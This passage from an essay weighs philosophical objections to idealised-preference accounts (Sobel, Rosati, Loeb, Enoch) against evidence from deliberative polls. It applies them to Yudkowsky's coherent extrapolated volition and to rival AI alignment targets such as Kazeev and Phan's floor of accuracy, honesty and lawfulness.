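David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that a person would need to know what each possible life is like from the inside to say which would be best for her. But some experiences rule out others. Someone who has lived in a modern city can't then experience a secluded religious life as a person who has known nothing else does. She could forget each life before starting the next and remember them all at the end, but she might still not weigh them fairly. Sobel also suggested that a fully informed person might see a return to ordinary ignorance as we would see severe brain damage, and so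 might give her original self terrible advice.

Connie Rosati added in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that someone would need a very different character to appreciate so many lives. The original person might have no reason to accept the judgement of somebody so unlike her.

Participants in deliberative polls hardly face this problem, because they change so little. At the end of the weekend, a participant has the same family, job and memories as before, and can say what persuaded her. But Sobel and Rosati doubt that a person could learn everything and still speak for herself, and the polls can't test that doubt because a weekend teaches only a tiny fraction of everything. The more a procedure teaches people, the less right they may have to speak for who they were before it.

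Small groups do give people some access to other lives. A homeowner who spends a weekend talking with a struggling tenant learns something that a table of rents leaves out. By Sobel's standard this is still only testimony, and it comes from about a dozen people at most.

Because opinions faded after Dallas, pollsters also have to decide whether to trust participants' opinions at the end of the event or the ones they hold back home. Railton's account suggests a question pollsters could ask on the last day: "What would you want yourself to support next year, when you are home and have forgotten most of this?" This comes closer than the usual questionnaire to asking what A+ would want if he found himself in A's position.

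### Does the order of learning matter?

In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), Don Loeb was among the philosophers who argued that a person's final wishes might depend on how she acquired the information. If she would want one thing after hearing about the drawbacks first and another after hearing about the benefits first, there may be no single thing she would want if she knew everything. Railton had left the same possibility open.

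Deliberative polls assign participants to small groups at random, so chance partly determines which arguments each person hears and when. If such differences have lasting effects, the groups' average answers should end up differing more than they would by chance alone. Suppose answers to a five-point question have a standard deviation of 1 and each group has 15 members. Chance alone would then give the group averages a standard deviation of 1/√15, or about 0.26. If the averages had a standard deviation of 0.40 after the discussions, the groups' different experiences would account for a standard deviation of about √(0.40² − 0.26²) = 0.30.

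The evidence from Manchester suggests that the other members of a participant's small group influence their opinions, but not much. Luskin and colleagues estimated this influence at about 4% of the scale, which is as large as a typical shift in the whole sample. But that estimate compares the most extreme of the twenty groups. If the groups' starting averages followed a bell curve, the effects of two groups one standard deviation apart would differ by only about 1% of the scale.

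The New Haven poll gives more direct evidence, because the researchers randomised the order of topics. The half that discussed tax-sharing in the afternoon moved about as far towards supporting it as the other half had in the morning.

Neither result does much to answer Loeb. All the groups in a deliberative poll share the same briefing materials and mostly hear the same experts, so they receive the most important information in nearly the same order. A better test would randomise the order in which groups hear the cases for and against a policy. Even if the groups reached the same opinion, the finding would apply only to a small set of arguments.

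Path dependence is also a more serious problem for Railton than for Yudkowsky, because Railton needs to know what A+ would want. Yudkowsky expects some spread, and says the machine should leave people's options open where it can't predict how they will develop. If people's predicted wishes agreed almost nowhere, Arbital suggests that the designers had probably chosen a bad method of prediction and should rethink it. But it also warns against trying a dozen methods until one passes, because that one would probably have the best-hidden flaws. A researcher who chooses which characteristics to hold constant in a statistical simulation after seeing the results runs the same risk on a smaller scale.

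### Why idealise at all?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked why the wants a person would have if she were better informed should count for more than the ones she has now. Consulting a good watch makes sense because there is a fact about the time, and a good watch is more likely to show it correctly. But some philosophers hold that nothing is good for a person independently of what she would want. They can't say that information helps her detect what is good for her, because on their view there is no independent fact to detect.

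In many cases the person's own aims provide an answer. Fred wants the diamond, and knowing which box it is in helps him get it. Likewise, learning that only 1% of the budget goes to foreign aid helps someone who wants a tenth of it to go there. In both cases we can call the new preference an improvement without assuming anything about ideal people, because it serves an aim the person already had.

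The answer fails when people's aims change. If a weekend with a tenant makes a homeowner care more about the poor, her earlier aims can't show that the change was for the better. How much Enoch's challenge matters to informed opinion therefore depends on how much of the change in opinion comes from changed values. There is little evidence on this, though the Manchester results look more like a change in views about means. Coherent extrapolated volition is much more vulnerable to the challenge, because Yudkowsky wants the machine to predict moral growth on the scale of the abolition of slavery.

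Yudkowsky replies that the machine would take into account any view about what we should care about instead, because a human brain produced that view. This explains why the machine wouldn't ignore the objection, but not why it should give more weight to our future answer than to our present one. Arbital's answer is slightly better because it says which changes would count as progress, namely those that come from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding ourselves better. Most people would probably accept that list, but Enoch could still ask what makes it the right one.

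### Does deliberation make wishes converge?

The most relevant study of convergence is *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013). Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean compared people's rankings of policy options before and after several deliberative polls. They measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a common ordering of the options along a line, as the New Haven researchers had done for tax-sharing. This share tended to rise, especially on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively, but agreement about which option was best did not generally increase.

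People can share a line and still disagree completely about where on it to stop. Suppose a town of 100 is choosing between no rent subsidy, a small one and a large one:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | None | Small | Large |
| 25 | Small | Large | None |
| 35 | Large | Small | None |

All 100 rankings fit the line from no subsidy to a large one. The small subsidy beats no subsidy by 60 to 40 and the large one by 65 to 35, so it is the clear majority winner, though only a quarter of the town likes it best. The shared line gives the town a stable way to decide, which is valuable in a democracy. Yudkowsky's definition of coherence is much stronger, since it requires strong agreement between people's extrapolated wishes that isn't countered by strong disagreement.

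The results from Dallas are a little closer to that standard, since the average gap between the parties fell from 3.9 points to 3.0. If every further weekend reduced the gap by the same proportion, it would fall below half a point after eight weekends in all. It might also stop falling at 2.8, if the remaining disagreement comes from values that no amount of discussion would change. We can't tell which from one weekend, and most of the change faded anyway.

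These figures probably understate how much people could agree on, because they cover only proposals that divided the parties. Polls about what the government should do may miss a broad consensus about what it must never do, such as wipe out the population. Yudkowsky would also require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

Counting supporters isn't enough, because strength of feeling also matters to Yudkowsky, but giving it more weight creates dangers. Arbital reports a problem that Thomas Cederborg found in one way of negotiating between different people's wishes. Suppose that if negotiations fail, a randomly chosen person will control the future, and that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for the rest. The rest value that hell at −100 and a good future at 1, so the expected value of failure for them is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would do better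 to let the 1% have everything in return for a promise to do no harm, which is worth 0. Better information about people's wishes wouldn't solve this, because the 1% really do want to create the hell.

### Critics who want a different target

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, reject the idea that disagreement ultimately comes from misunderstanding and that everyone's better self would endorse the same objective. They hold that societies work despite deep disagreement because they have ways of resolving conflicts, such as laws, customs and a shared sense of what is appropriate, and that a project to align everybody could easily become one group imposing its values on the others. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) describes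 the assumption that rational people would converge as an axiom, and explores what AI safety would look like without it. The title comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a large quilt rather than to seeing a deep truth more clearly.

Deliberative poll findings fit this view quite well, since disagreement shrank without disappearing. But they don't refute Yudkowsky, who never required people to agree on everything and expects the machine to do nothing where they disagree. The critics' objection is strongest if people would agree on so little that the machine could hardly help anyone, and a weekend of discussion about divisive policies can't show whether that is so.

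Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that an AI shouldn't adopt a view merely because many people hold it. They point out that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. They would train AI to be competent within limits set by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, whatever the public prefers. Within those limits, AI could adapt to people's different views on matters such as economic growth and conservation.

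Kazeev and Phan share Yudkowsky's preference for ideals over everyday wants, but they object that he still defines correctness by what humanity would want. If idealised people approved of deceiving someone for their own good, a machine that followed them would deceive. Kazeev and Phan set a floor of minimum standards that forbids this. They add that any extrapolation needs accuracy and competence, and that researchers can already test an AI for both. This is a considerable advantage, because nobody can check a prediction of humanity's final wishes.

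However, the floor leaves most political questions open. Two accurate, honest and lawful advisers can disagree about how much to spend on foreign aid, so a government would still need to know what its citizens want, and preferably what they would want if they knew the right figures. Kazeev and Phan also defend the floor as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would like to have. A deliberative poll could test this claim about informed opinion.
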